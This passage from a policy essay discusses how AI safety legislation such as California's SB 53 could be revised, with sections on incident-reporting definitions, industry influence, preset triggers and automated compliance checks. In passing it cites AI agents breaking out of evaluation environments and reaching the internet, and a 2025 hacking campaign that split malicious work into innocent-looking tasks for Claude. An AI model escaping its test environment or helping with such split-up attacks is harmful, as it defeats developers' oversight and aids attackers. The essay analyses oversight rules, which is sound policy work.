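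Statisticians guard against overfitting by testing a model on data they did not use to build it, and legislators could similarly test a draft rule on known incidents other than those that prompted it. The proposed duty to report any loss of control would cover Anthropic's three break-ins, once the company had found them. It would probably not cover the hacking campaign of 2025, in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. The model did what its users asked, so Anthropic had not lost control of it in the usual sense. A legislature that wants reports of such cases needs a separate category for serious misuse.

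### Industry influence

Every revision gives companies another chance to weaken the rules. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its sponsors answered opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. A year later, the state's report recommended independent assessment again.

Influence can also work through the small pool of experts the state depends on. Tino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 report that SB 53 drew on and contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and in November he welcomed the state's recommendations for the company. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since he supported independent evaluation before he took the job.

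The state needs companies' advice because they know the most about their own models, but it can make that advice public. According to its privacy notice, the Department of Technology may publish every comment on SB 53's definitions under the submitter's name. The governor's office could do the same with comments on draft bills. Outsiders could then see which changes a company had asked for and compare them with its conduct.

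### Legal uncertainty

Frequent revision burdens companies, since a developer that starts a long training run under one set of rules may finish it under another. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expected California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, to shape its practice for years. Companies may also challenge the new laws in court, which could delay a rule for longer than the legislature did. Wiblin thinks they would most likely argue that the laws restrict free speech, regulate conduct outside California, or allow a shutdown without due process.

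The state could revise reporting duties several times a year, because a new duty can apply to the next incident without disrupting work already in progress. Thresholds that decide which companies the law covers should change less often and with more notice, because companies plan around them. SB 53 does the reverse, providing for a yearly review of the thresholds but no regular review of the incident definition.

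### Principles first

Regulators can reduce the need for revision by writing rules that don't go out of date quickly. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles and adding specific rules as knowledge grows. The Hugging Face case is a small test of this advice. California, whose definition of an incident is fairly specific, received no report, while OpenAI notified the Commission, whose definition is broader.

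This is only one case, and OpenAI may have notified the Commission for other reasons. The RubyGems incident suggests the opposite, because the AI Office received no formal report. A broad definition works only if the regulator is willing to say when a company has read it too narrowly. Schuett and colleagues therefore wanted governments to urgently build up their expertise.

A regulator can combine a broad duty with a list of specific examples. The law could require developers to report any serious failure to control a model, and officials could keep a list of examples that always count, such as an escape from a test environment. Officials could add an example in weeks without changing the duty. The AI Office could do something similar now through guidelines.

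### Triggers set in advance

A legislature can also decide in advance what will happen if a certain event occurs, which avoids the delay of passing a new law. California's air regulator has proposed a rule of this kind for projects that store carbon dioxide underground, where injection can cause earthquakes. Under its system of green, yellow and red lights, a red light would require operators to stop injecting immediately and get the regulator's approval before restarting, according to National Law Review's *California Proposed Rules Would Add New Regulatory Layer to CCUS Projects*.

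An equivalent rule for AI could apply when a developer's agents reach the open internet without permission during an evaluation. The developer would have to stop running that type of evaluation until an outside evaluator had checked the repair. It would know the consequence in advance, and the state wouldn't have to debate it during a crisis. But the rule would also give developers a reason not to look for escapes, or not to call them escapes, so it would work only if someone other than the developer could inspect the logs.

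The proposed cap on automated AI research is only partly a trigger, because officials would have to judge when the research had created a material risk of catastrophe before the state could impose it. A numerical trigger would be faster. Suppose the share of computing power that a company uses for automated research starts at 10% and doubles every four months. Quarterly reports would show about 17%, 28%, 48% and 80%. A trigger at 25% would take effect at the second report, after six months, while yearly reviews would show 10% and then 80%.

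Wiblin warns that a company could stay below 25% by relabeling some of the research. The number is also arbitrary, since nobody knows what share is dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to have the threshold trigger an investigation and a temporary limit on further increases. Officials would then decide on a longer cap after examining what the systems actually do.

### Duties that begin when compliance is cheap

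Some useful duties are too expensive to impose today. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. At 10 minutes a run, a person would need more than 23,000 hours to read them all, or about 12 years of full-time work. At 50 cents a run, an AI system could do it for about $70,000. The time and price per run are invented, but they show how a duty to check every run could become affordable within a few years.

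Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose that legislatures pass some duties in advance with an "automatability trigger", so that they begin only when AI has reduced the cost of compliance below a set level. This answers the objection that early regulation burdens companies, and the duties would begin without another vote.

It is hard to tell when compliance has become cheap. A developer that doesn't want the duty has a reason to overstate its cost, so the state would need an outside estimate, perhaps based on what auditors charge for the service. Cheap checks may also work poorly. METR described the AI agents that helped it read OpenAI's transcripts as often unreliable, and a model that checks another from the same developer may miss the same things. Before the duty began, inspectors could hide known violations in a sample of logs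 and measure how many the automated system found.

Such a trigger suits duties that can wait, like reviewing every routine log. It doesn't suit a duty to report a loss of control, which takes little more than a phone call and a short written account. The trigger also depends on when AI becomes good at compliance, and models may become dangerous before then.
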